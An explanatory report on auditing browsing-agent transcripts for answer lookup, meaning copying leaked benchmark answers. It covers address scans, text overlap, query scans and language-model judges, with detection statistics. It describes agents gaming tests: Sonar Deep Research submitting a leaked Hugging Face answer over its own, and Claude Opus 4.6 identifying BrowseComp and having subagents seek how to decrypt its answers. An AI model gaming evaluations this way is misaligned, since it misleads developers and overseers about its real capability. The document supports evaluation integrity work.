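# Detecting answer lookup by auditing the transcripts of browsing agents

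## What answer lookup is and what a transcript can show

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web and opens pages over many steps before it answers. Developers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose answers the evaluator already has, and report the share the agent gets right. Many of these questions are on the public web, often with their answers. An agent can therefore find a page that contains both and copy the answer instead of solving the question as intended, which is called answer lookup. A scorer that compares only final answers gives full marks in either case, so evaluators who want to distinguish the two read the transcript, which is the logged record of the run.

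*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of one such run, with the answer blacked out to avoid spreading it further. The agent was Sonar Deep Research, from the search company Perplexity, and the question came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The agent worked out a wrong answer, but its searches also returned a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. A third party had uploaded that copy publicly, with the correct answers included. In its visible reasoning, the agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset, then submitted the dataset's answer instead.

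Han and colleagues named the problem search-time contamination, meaning that test material reaches the agent through its own searches during the evaluation. In the older sense, contamination means that test questions got into a model's training data. Han and colleagues' definition is broader than answer lookup because it covers any clue to the answer that derives from the test set. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such contamination by severity. In the mildest cases, a search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, for instance because they contain its name. In more severe cases, a page contains the question's wording, or the article the question was based on, but not the answer. The agent can simply copy the answer only in the most severe cases, where the page contains both the question and the answer.

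In one example, Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba, was reasoning through a medical exam question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that had the question and the answer. The agent then abandoned its own reasoning for what it had read. Copying an answer can take more than one turn, because websites often print the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order. An agent can pick the wrong option at first and correct itself a turn or two later, so an auditor who checked only the turn right after the page opened could wrongly conclude that the lookup had failed.

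### The tests that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across more than a hundred fields. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp as a set of 1,266 questions with short answers, written by people to be hard to solve but easy to check. The English version of MedQA that Wang and colleagues used has 1,273 four-option questions from the United States medical licensing exam.

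Of these, only BrowseComp was designed for browsing. The others test knowledge or reasoning, and evaluators later ran them with a search tool.

### What a transcript records

Wang and colleagues write a run as a sequence:

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T)}

Here q is the question. Each turn has reasoning τ, an action a, and an observation o, which is what the action returned. The last action is the final answer. Before that, the agent mostly searches, sending a query and getting back a ranked list of addresses with short snippets, or visits, opening one of those addresses and reading its content. A full transcript therefore contains every query, every result list, every page opened and the text it returned, any reasoning the developer makes visible, and the final answer.

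Even a full transcript can leave out evidence. The visit tool may give the agent only an extract or summary of a page, and the log may not keep the page itself. Evidence can also be lost in long runs, when the software around the model periodically replaces the history with a shorter version so that the model can keep going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes BrowseComp runs of up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with this compression starting at 50,000. In another configuration, a top-level agent had no search tools and sent subagents to do the research. An answer that a subagent copied from a leaked dataset could reach the top level looking like an ordinary finding, so the auditor needs the subagents' logs as well.

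An audit also involves a lot of reading. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests with 6,803 questions in total, and the turn counts they reported add up to about 75,000.

Commercial systems usually give outsiders only a finished summary and a list of reference URLs. For Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, Wang and colleagues had to compare each question with the content of the listed pages and then confirm the matches by hand. This method can show that the agent visited a page containing the answer, but not which query led there or whether the agent had already settled on an answer by then.

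### Exposure, use and score change

An audit has to separate three questions: whether the answer appeared in something the agent retrieved (exposure), whether the agent's final answer depended on it (use), and whether the score would have been lower if the answer had been out of reach (score inflation, when added up over the whole test).

The opportunity for lookup comes before any of these. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) counts a benchmark as open to lookup when the agent has a retrieval tool, the prompt contains something it could search for, and there is positive evidence that nobody blocked the route. Establishing that an agent took that route requires examining the run. "A suspicious trace is therefore evidence of exposure," Luo and Peng (2026) write in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, but they say that such a trace does not by itself show that the agent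 succeeded because of the exposed answer.

An agent can apparently retrieve an answer and not use it. MedXpertQA is a harder medical test with ten options per question. On 22 of its questions, Wang and colleagues' detector found a page with the answer but no separate leak of the question's context. The agent got 16 of the 22 right (72.73%), so in the other six runs it apparently had the correct answer in front of it and submitted something else. One or two of those six could instead be copying errors from a page with shuffled options, or mistakes by the detector.

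Use can also leave the score where it was. When Anthropic re-examined its multi-agent BrowseComp run, an improved detection pipeline flagged 11 solutions as unintended. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and ran those 11 questions again, and the model still got 8 of them right. The reported score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, the equivalent of three questions. Had Anthropic marked all 11 as wrong, the fall would have been nearly four times as large. It did exactly that for three flagged solutions in its best single-agent run, which it chose not to repeat. Each rule is defensible, but they measure different things: marking a flagged answer wrong penalises the lookup, while a re-run estimates what the lookup was worth. (One re-run is a noisy estimate, since an agent may succeed on a question today and fail on it tomorrow.)

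The arithmetic behind score inflation is simple. If f is the share of runs with a leak, A_open the accuracy on those runs, and A_closed the accuracy on the same questions after somebody closes the leak, then

score inflation ≈ f × (A_open − A_closed)

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities for several openly available search agents. They labelled 11.2% of Agents-A1's runs as leaked, and accuracy on those runs fell from 91.6% to 46.5% once they put defences in place. Multiplying the leaked share by that fall gives about 5 points, close to the measured drop of 5.1 in the overall score. For Apodex-mini, they labelled 3.3% of runs as leaked. It could evidently solve most of those questions without the leaked answers, since its accuracy on them fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%, and its overall score changed by 0.1 points.

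The gap between how often an agent finds leaked answers and how much its score rises is largest when a strong model takes an easy test. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Leaks could have added at most three points, because the model missed only three questions without search. The scores alone would not have revealed the leaks, and reading the 60% as score inflation would have greatly overestimated their effect.

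A transcript can establish exposure if the log preserves what the agent read. It can also provide good evidence of use, especially when the agent's reasoning is visible and its answer changes right after it opens a page. A transcript alone can't show score inflation, because that depends on how the agent would have done without the page.

### Where research ends and lookup begins

Any lookup is cheating on a closed-book exam, but evaluators who give an agent a search tool permit some lookup and must decide which kinds. On BrowseComp, the agent's task is to find the page that contains the fact, not a copy of the benchmark. The two look much the same at a glance because both involve a query, a result list, a page and an answer.

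The awkward cases involve the document used to write the question. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can collect and organise the literature on a topic, and scores them against the reference lists and structure of 72 published survey articles. After a check of all 504 runs by seven agents, the paper reports 119 retrievals of the survey behind the task, whose reference list the agent could have copied. It also reports 2,542 retrievals of other surveys that the experts themselves had cited, and rightly counts those as legitimate. Both groups consist of surveys, and a retrieval is suspect because of its relation to the answer key, so an auditor needs the key to identify the suspect ones.

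Contamination is harder to judge on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of biomedical papers. In the original test, the model receives the abstract and must answer yes, no or maybe. Wang and colleagues ran Valyu, a commercial agent that can search the PubMed database, on 100 of these questions and reported leakage in most of them (65 of 100 in their appendix, 78% in their main text). That is contamination if the purpose was to test whether the agent can reason without the paper. But the original task is to draw a conclusion from the abstract, and an agent that also has to find the abstract arguably does more than that task requires.

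Evaluators define answer lookup differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents on many benchmarks and analyses their logs, treats searching for the benchmark's answers online as a shortcut, a definition that emphasises what the agent was trying to do. Wang and colleagues look instead at what the page contains. Their strictest category requires a long verbatim stretch of the question together with its correct answer, and excludes similar practice questions and general literature from which the answer could be deduced. The page rule is easier to apply consistently, but it misses an agent that searches for the answer key by name and fails to find it, which matters to readers interested in the agent's conduct.

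### Measuring the detector

Any method of finding answer lookup makes mistakes, and four terms describe them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, 30 of which contain answer lookup, and a detector flags 44 as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer lookup | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| No answer lookup | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

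The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain lookup (30 of 1,000, or 3%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of transcripts with lookup that the detector flags (24 of 30, or 80%). Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it does not flag (950 of 970, or about 98%). Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain lookup (24 of 44, or about 55%).

So a detector with a false-alarm rate of 2% is wrong nearly half the time it raises a flag, because clean transcripts far outnumber those that show answer lookup. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 30%, precision would be about 94%. A precision figure from a badly leaked test does not apply to a cleaner one. Precision also takes the least work to measure of the four, since it requires reading only the flagged transcripts, while sensitivity requires reading unflagged ones too.

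### Why prevention is not enough

Evaluators try to keep the answers away from the agent, which would be simpler than detecting lookup afterwards. They use blocklists of sites or addresses that the agent's search and page-opening tools will not return. Benchmark authors can gate a dataset, so that users must request access before downloading it. They can also insert a canary string, a line of marker text that lets model developers recognise test data and leave it out of training.

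All of these safeguards depend on the cooperation of people who copy the data. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are both gated on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues traced the leaks they saw to open copies that third parties had uploaded. Anyone with access to the gated version can make such a copy, on purpose or by accident. Some of the uploaders had also removed the canary strings. Canary strings are meant to help developers filter benchmark data out of training sets, so a search tool will return a page that contains one unless someone has configured it to check.

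A blocklist fails differently, because it covers only the leaks its compilers know about. The one that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 patterns. Some cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the study site Course Hero. Others cover a single post on X, one Hacker News thread and one article on a Chinese news site, which suggests that someone found them one at a time. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly turn up in papers, leaderboards and logs, so studying a benchmark helps to leak it. Blocking more broadly would also cut agents off from pages they might legitimately need, including some on Hugging Face and GitHub.

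In addition to using the blocklist, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript from the web-enabled run. Anthropic then checked the flagged transcripts by hand and marked confirmed lookups as wrong. Later that month, an improved pipeline found three more lookups that both the blocklist and the first review had missed, and the published score went from 53.1% to 53.0%.

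## Scanning logged addresses, queries and page text

The simplest way to find answer lookup is to search the transcript for strings that a clean run would not normally contain, such as the address of a known copy of the test. A short script can do this without a language model, and anyone who reruns it on the same logs gets the same flags. The hard part is choosing strings that appear in most lookups but in few clean runs.

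### The simplest rule

Han and colleagues used a rule that fits in a few lines of code. For each question, their checker flags the run if any address the agent retrieved contains both "huggingface" and the name of the test ("hle" for Humanity's Last Exam, "gpqa" for GPQA, or any of three spellings for SimpleQA). The checker needs only the list of sources, so evaluators can also use it on commercial agents that hide their queries and reasoning.

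In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on the three tests and got these flags:

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

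The totals exclude runs that failed for technical reasons, including 121 of Sonar Deep Research's runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The GPQA figures count runs, not questions, because the evaluators ran the whole test four times. The three agents have nearly the same rate on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because they share one company's search system. On GPQA, however, Sonar Deep Research's rate is about twice Sonar Reasoning Pro's.

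These percentages measure only one route to the answers. A copy on GitHub, a homework site or a blog doesn't trigger the rule, and Han and colleagues say that their checker covers only Hugging Face sources "named in a particular manner". The comparison is case-sensitive, so the checker would miss a dataset uploaded as "HLE" in capitals. It would also miss one called "humanitys-last-exam". The letters "hle" occur in "athlete", so a Hugging Face dataset of sports results could set off a false alarm.

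The rule also doesn't depend on what was on the page. Wang and colleagues object that a repository may hide its answers or store them apart from the questions, so an agent can retrieve a matching address without seeing an answer.

Han and colleagues also found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that several of the companies' retrieval tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A near-zero count of these links is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not look up answers. Wang and colleagues later found 60 MedQA leaks for Gemini Deep Research. The two results don't conflict, because the later one came from a different test and probably a newer system, but an auditor who checked only for Hugging Face links could easily have missed most of those leaks.

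### Longer lists of addresses

Auditors who know where the answers are can write a short, exact list of addresses to search for. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agents could browse the web, but the rules barred them from using the original code or other people's replications, and each paper came with a list of forbidden addresses. After the runs, a script searched the logs for those addresses and people reviewed the hits. They confirmed 10 violations in 646 runs and gave each a score of 0. Even exact matches need this review, because a search engine can list a repository that the agent never opens, and many papers print the address of their own code, which then appears in the log when the agent reads the paper.

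Copies of exam questions are much more scattered, so Wang and colleagues used a broad list. One part applies to all six of their medical tests. It includes the datasets section of Hugging Face, all of GitHub, study sites such as Quizlet, Course Hero and Scribd, and words that might appear anywhere in an address, such as "MCQ" (multiple-choice question), "quiz", "question" and "test". The other part is specific to each test and contains the test's name and places known to hold its questions. For MedXpertQA, those places are limited to the address of one research paper containing leaked questions, while for MedMCQA, a test drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, they include all of Facebook.

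One match anywhere in a list of search results triggers a flag, even if the agent never opens the page. Because these words are so common, many matches will be false positives. "Test" is part of "latest" and "testosterone", and it is likely to appear in the address of any page about blood tests, which an agent should be reading for a medical question. "Question" would match a hospital's page of frequently asked questions.

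An address match is better evidence that the agent had an opportunity to find the answer than that it was looking for it. The search engine chooses which addresses to return, and an agent that searches for a patient's symptoms can get a flashcard site without looking for one. Wang and colleagues therefore read too much into a match when they treat it as a sign that the agent was looking for the benchmark itself.

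Still, a list for scanning can reasonably be broader than a blocklist, because scanning for GitHub doesn't stop the agent from opening its pages. It only gives reviewers more flags to check. How many more depends on how often the matches are innocent, which can be estimated from the counts below.

A list of addresses can't distinguish some leaks from legitimate searches. On PubMedQA, Valyu found the leaked abstracts on PubMed, the database it was supposed to search, so flagging PubMed addresses would flag nearly every run.

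### Comparing the page with the question

Han and colleagues recommended supplementing address filters with a check for whether the retrieved page contains the test question, and Wang and colleagues implemented this check.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of contamination: benchmark metadata leakage (an address that points to the benchmark), question-context leakage (the question or its source, without the answer) and explicit answer leakage (the question and answer together). Their address patterns detect only metadata leakage. One run can contain all three at different turns.

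To detect the question's wording, they calculate

overlap = (length of the longest common substring of question and page) ÷ (length of question)

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken stretch of text that appears in both the page and the question. Dividing its length by the question's length makes long and short questions comparable, and an overlap of 1 means the page contains the whole question word for word.

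Suppose that a test asks: "A 34-year-old woman has had fever, joint pain and a facial rash for two weeks. Which antibody is most specific?" The question is made up for illustration and has 20 words. Counting words instead of characters, to keep the numbers small, four pages might score as follows:

| Page | Longest shared stretch | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flashcard with the exact question and the answer | 20 words | 1.00 |
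| Forum post with the exact question and no answer | 20 words | 1.00 |
| Exam site with the answer, but "2 weeks" instead of "two weeks" | 13 words | 0.65 |
| Encyclopedia article listing "fever, joint pain and a facial rash" | 7 words | 0.35 |

The auditor has to choose a cut-off score. A cut-off of 0.9 would miss the exam site because of one retyped word, while 0.3 would flag an ordinary encyclopedia article. Here 0.5 separates the two, but if the exam site's copy had small changes at the seventh and fourteenth words, its longest matching stretch would be only six words and it would score 0.30, below the encyclopedia article. Line breaks and mathematical notation can also interrupt a match, and a paraphrase or translation may share almost no unbroken text with the original.

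Counting short shared sequences is another option, and the result depends less on where the changes fall. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* breaks texts into every sequence of five tokens, then divides the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both. This works for comparing test items of similar length, as the audit did, but it would work badly on a whole web page. The 20-word question has 16 five-word sequences and a 2,000-word page has 1,996, so a page containing the entire question would score under 1%. Dividing by the question's 16 sequences alone would solve this.

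None of these measures can distinguish the flashcard from the forum post, because they compare only the question. Searching the page for the answer as well is unreliable, because a multiple-choice answer may be just the letter C, and if the answer is the name of a common drug, any good page on the disease will contain it. The check has to establish whether the page gives it as the answer to that question. Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge to decide this, and took any page it marked as an explicit leak out of the question-context category.

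A page that contains the question but not the answer is still a reason to read the rest of the transcript. On four of the six tests, Wang and colleagues found that once an agent had retrieved the question's wording, its chance of reaching the answer at any given later turn was 2.5 to 6.7 times as high as before. (The Humanity's Last Exam subset had too few cases to tell.) This is probably because questions copied to one site tend to be copied to others.

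Auditors can compare text only if they have the text of the pages. If the log contains only addresses, the auditor has to download the pages again, and they may have changed. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies they found to be taken down or gated, so a later auditor may be unable to check what those pages contained.

### How often an address match is a false alarm

For runs of Tongyi Deep Research, Wang and colleagues reported how many questions in each test had each combination of leaks. These counts show how often an address match came with an exposed answer. The last two columns below are calculated from them, counting an exposed answer as a real case. The false-alarm rate is the share of questions with no recorded answer leak that still had an address match. Medbullets consists of practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, and HLE-149 is a checked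 set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | Questions | Average turns | Address matched | Answer exposed | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 6.2 | 162 | 42 | 26% | 24% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 6.6 | 401 | 34 | 8% | 30% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9.9 | 95 | 9 | 9% | 30% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 10.2 | 994 | 23 | 2% | 40% |
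| HLE-149 | 149 | 14.2 | 72 | 3 | 4% | 47% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 15.9 | 1,556 | 507 | 33% | 66% |

Across all six tests, 3,280 of the 6,803 questions matched, and 618 of those (19%) had an exposed answer. An auditor who treated every match as a lookup would be wrong about four times out of five. On MedXpertQA, the agent retrieved the answer in one of every 43 flagged runs.

The address patterns had both their highest precision and their highest false-alarm rate on MedMCQA. Precision was high because nearly a quarter of MedMCQA's questions had an exposed answer, compared with about 1% on MedXpertQA. This is the base-rate effect described earlier.

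The false-alarm rate also rises consistently with the number of turns across these six tests. This makes sense because the rule needs only one match in the whole run, so longer runs have more chances to trigger it. Wang and colleagues counted address matches in roughly 9 to 13% of turns on five of the tests and in 23% on MedMCQA, possibly because of the Facebook pattern. Six tests are too few to show that the rate generally rises with run length, and harder questions may lead agents to different sites as well as to longer searches. But if it does, broad address lists will become less useful as agents run longer, because almost every transcript will contain the word "test" in some address. Counting matches per turn, or counting only pages the agent opened, should help.

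Adding the text comparison makes a much larger difference. Only 763 of the 3,280 matched questions also had a page with the question's context or an explicit answer leak, and 618 of those (81%) had the answer. On MedQA, flags would fall from 401 to 50, of which 34 would be real. These figures assume that the text measure would catch every page the judge marked as an explicit leak. This is plausible because the judge's instructions require a long verbatim stretch of the question, but retyped copies could reduce the count.

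The counts can't give the sensitivity of address matching. Wang and colleagues treated the more severe leaks as something that happens only after an address has matched, so their table has no place for an answer found at an unlisted address. A leak on an obscure forum would simply be absent, and the 618 may therefore be too low. They acknowledge that sites outside their patterns may also contain benchmark questions. To measure what the patterns miss, somebody would have to take a random sample of runs with no address match and compare every retrieved page with the question. (Any leaks found that way would push the false-alarm rates in the table slightly higher, because fewer questions would count as clean.)

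### Scanning the agent's own queries

Queries are better evidence than addresses of what an agent was trying to find, because the agent writes the queries but a search engine chooses the addresses. A scan can check each query for the name of the test, a long stretch of the question, or phrases such as "answer key" and "dataset". It can also detect failed attempts, which leave a query in the log but no suspicious page.

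The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a list of known benchmarks to identify the test it was taking, then had subagents search for BrowseComp and how to decrypt its answers. Searching the logged queries for the word "BrowseComp" would have caught this run, provided that the log included the subagents' queries.

Most cases will be less clear. Some benchmark names have other meanings. GAIA is a test for AI assistants, but an agent answering an astronomy question may well search for the Gaia space telescope. Requests for a "dataset" are routine in scientific research. An agent may also start by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question, as a person would, especially on a test like BrowseComp, where finding the right page is the whole task.

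Pasting question text into a search is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, but it can lead to the answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* tested this on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of programming tasks based on real bugs in public software. The auditors wrote two queries for each task, one with its identifier and one with ten distinctive consecutive tokens from its description. They entered all 40 into OpenAI's web search on 25 August 2026. For 35 queries, the top ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven queries led directly to the solution and another 23 led to part of it. The test included no agent-written queries and covered one search service on one day, but it shows that ten tokens copied from a task can be enough to find its published solution, whatever the searcher intended.

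Few published audits have scanned queries in this way. Wang and colleagues had Tongyi Deep Research's full queries but inferred its intentions from the returned addresses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, but the researchers used a language model to help find this behaviour in the logs. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* audited that leaderboard and did scan for possible benchmark lookups, in the configurations where it had execution traces. None of these projects reports precision or sensitivity for scanning queries, so it is still unclear whether this works better than scanning addresses.

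A query scan would also miss accidental lookups. If an agent searches for a patient's symptoms and the search engine returns a homework page with the question and answer, nothing in the query looks wrong. The auditor needs the page text to catch these cases.

### What a flag is good for

With false-alarm rates this high, evaluators should not change a score because of an address match alone. Audits that use scans generally do so to decide where to look.

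*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool called HackDetect. It first filters the transcript for suspicious events, such as a visit to a private file, and stores each one with a pointer to its place in the log. The filter deliberately flags too much and leaves the verdict to a language-model judge, which examines the flagged events one at a time. A pattern match is "insufficient by itself" for a positive finding. In one programming run, the filter flagged the agent for accessing an environment variable, a setting stored by the operating system. The judge dismissed the flag because the agent had accessed the variable in a script it wrote to check its own work.

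HackDetect does not give the judge the full transcript, which can run to several megabytes. The judge can open more of the record when it needs context, but it needs some indication of where to look, a limitation Shao and colleagues acknowledge. If the filter misses a lookup and no other flag leads the judge to it, the audit will probably miss it too.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used the scan only as a hint. They audited 3,810 successful runs, mostly on programming tasks, and first scanned each one for patterns such as connections to outside hosts or commands that read the project's git history, its record of past changes, which may include the solution. A judge then read every run, flagged or not, alongside the scan's results. A missed pattern makes the judge's work harder but does not remove the run from the audit. However,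 the scan does not reduce the number of runs the judge has to read.

For the git flags, Luo and colleagues also compared what the command returned with the code the agent submitted. This check takes little effort and helps show whether the agent used the answer or was only exposed to it. It would be easy to adapt for browsing agents by comparing the answer on a leaked page with the agent's final answer, but a match would be weaker evidence. Long pieces of code rarely match by chance, while an agent that solved a four-option question honestly will usually give the same letter as the leaked page.

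*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* sets the strictest standard for following up flags. It covers nine benchmark configurations from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and treats search results, text overlaps and trace flags only as leads. To confirm a lead, an author had to check the original source and establish which benchmark was involved, how the material had leaked, and which software version the evidence applied to. The audit treated missing evidence as unknown rather than as a sign that a benchmark was clean.

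Under these rules, none of the nine configurations had a confirmed case of an agent retrieving test material during evaluation, although the auditors judged the route fully open in seven and partly open in two. The closest was GAIA. The leaderboard's own records list 29 visits to copies of that test, which an address scan would presumably have flagged. But a different agent from the one in the audited configuration made those visits, so the auditors recorded the case as unknown. That seems right for a claim about a particular agent, though an evaluator who wants to know whether agents can find GAIA's answers should take the 29 visits seriously.

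Human reviewers also make errors. Before discussing their differences, two authors independently made 117 judgments and agreed on 90 of them (76.9%). They agreed on whether an incident had occurred, and of what kind, for only four of the nine configurations.

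## Language-model judges that read the transcript

A text scan can't reliably tell whether a page that contains a question also answers it, and a large evaluation produces more pages than people have time to read. Evaluators can instead use a judge, a language model that receives part or all of a transcript and instructions on what to look for. Two research groups have checked such judges against human readers and got very different results, probably in large part because they asked their judges to decide different things.

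### How to build a judge

A judge needs at least the test question, its correct answer and the text of one page that the agent retrieved. At most, it receives the whole transcript, the correct answer and the rules of the task. Judging one page at a time keeps each decision simple, but the judge can't see what the agent did before and after. A judge with the whole transcript can see that the agent searched for the benchmark by name or changed its answer after opening a page. However, whole transcripts are long, and language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend splitting long transcripts into smaller units or giving the judge only certain messages, such as the results of tool calls. They leave open how much reliability a judge loses as transcripts get longer.

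In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators move away from open questions such as "did the agent cheat?" and first decide what the analysis has to establish, because this determines how much proof it needs. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database may need only a few confirmed incidents. People can easily discard false alarms in such a search, so the judge should above all avoid missing incidents. Correcting a benchmark score is more demanding, because the evaluator has to find most of the lookups and every false alarm that isn't caught wrongly lowers an agent's score.

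To detect answer lookup, evaluators should ask the judge whether the agent saw the answer key, used it or deliberately searched for it, rather than whether it cheated. They can ask one of these questions or ask all three separately.

The rubric then defines each possible verdict, ideally with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Dubois and colleagues advise asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict, and for the passage it relied on, because judges sometimes cite things that aren't in the transcript. A reviewer can then go straight to the passage. A fixed output format lets a script collect the verdicts. The prompt should also mark where the transcript begins and ends, since judges sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript.

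People then check the flags, along with a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

### A judge that compares one page with one question

Wang and colleagues built a narrow judge to find pages that contained both a test question and its answer. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the correct answer and the retrieved web content. They told it to flag only content that contained long verbatim stretches of the question and explicitly paired them with the correct answer, for example on the same flashcard or in the same forum post.

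Much of the prompt covers what the judge must not flag, including similar questions with a different patient age or laboratory value. A flashcard with the earlier made-up question about a 34-year-old woman and its answer meets both conditions. If the flashcard described a 52-year-old woman instead, it would not meet both, although it would probably help the agent just as much.

The judge returns brief reasoning on the two conditions, followed by "true" or "false". It is never given the agent's final answer, so a flag can establish that the agent was exposed to an answer but not that the agent used it.

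The judge flagged 39 turns on MedQA. Wang and colleagues checked them all by hand and found that 37 were correctly flagged, a precision of about 95%. They did not check the unflagged turns, so the number of leaks the judge missed is unknown. For Medbullets, they labelled the first 160 of the 298 questions themselves. Measured against those labels, the judge had a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 83%.

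The sensitivity figure comes from very few leaks. The judge flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets, so 83.33% must mean that it caught either 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. With 5 of 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to over 99%. This check was too small to show whether the judge is very good at finding leaks.

There is better evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. Its two wrong flags on MedQA affected at most two of the roughly 1,240 questions without a leak, so its specificity there was at least 99.8%.

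These figures apply only to leaks that fit Wang and colleagues' definition. A judge that follows its instructions perfectly will still miss translated or heavily reworded questions, and answer keys printed on a different page from the questions. It may also miss leaks that appear in the log only as a summary.

### A judge that reads the whole run

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) takes a much broader approach, with judges for four kinds of benchmark flaw. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built the judges with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs. The judge relevant here looks for "ground truth access", meaning that the agent could access information that let it pass without doing the task as intended.

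This judge receives the whole transcript with numbered messages. It also gets the expected answer and a model solution, if the benchmark provides them. It then assigns a grade:

| Grade | What the judge should have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign that the agent could reach the answer, or only failed attempts |
| 1 | Material the agent perhaps shouldn't have had, of unclear use |
| 2 | Forbidden material, such as a published solution, that wasn't enough to pass the task |
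| 3 | The answer itself, which the agent reached and passed the task with |

Mohl and colleagues counted grades 2 and 3 as flags. Their judge chooses between the two grades by deciding whether the agent benefited from what it found. Wang and colleagues' judge never has to make that decision.

The judge's instructions cover answers left in the task description, code comments or earlier messages, as well as signs that the model memorised the test during training. If the task doesn't allow web search, the judge should treat any search as a minor violation, even if it found nothing useful. The judge should flag doubtful cases, because a person can check them later.

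One clear case comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The agent was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. Instead, it opened the plotting script, which contained both labels, and never ran anything. Sonnet 4.6 quoted the two lines of code containing the labels and assigned a 3, the same score the human grader gave.

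Mohl and colleagues ran the judge on 1,081 transcripts, once with GPT-5.4 and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The transcripts came from five benchmarks: two programming tests, CORE-Bench, CVE-Bench (breaking into vulnerable web applications) and Tau2 (simulated customer service). None of these tests web question answering, and most of the leaks the paper describes were in files or task descriptions, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide to how well the judge would work on browsing agents.

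People read 333 of the transcripts. Violations were rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to measure sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues instead aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. If a benchmark has 200 unflagged transcripts and people read 25, each of the 25 counts as eight.

GPT-5.4 caught 52 of the 62 violations (84%) in the transcripts that people read. Its sensitivity falls to 0.70 after weighting, because the ten violations it missed came from the thinly sampled unflagged group, where each transcript stands for several unread ones. Its specificity was 0.84 and its precision 0.39. Sonnet 4.6 flagged fewer transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.42, specificity of 0.95 and precision of 0.62. Neither model is accurate enough to replace human review, because most of GPT-5.4's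 flags were wrong and Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the violations.

Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the judges and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound. However, the figures may be too high, because the people grading the test transcripts could see the judges' output. Graders may be inclined to agree with a confident explanation, and they may read less carefully when both judges found nothing, and so overlook a leak that the judges missed. In an earlier set of 298 transcripts graded without the judges' output, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.53 and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.47. That set contained a different mix of tasks, so the comparison can't show how much seeing the judges' output affected the figures.

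### Where the broad judge went wrong

The judge flagged almost every CVE-Bench run as potentially problematic. It was instructed to look for agents that obtain hidden information, but an agent in this test has to break into a web application and get information that its owner tried to protect, so every competent run fits that description. The instructions were reasonable in general but didn't suit this test.

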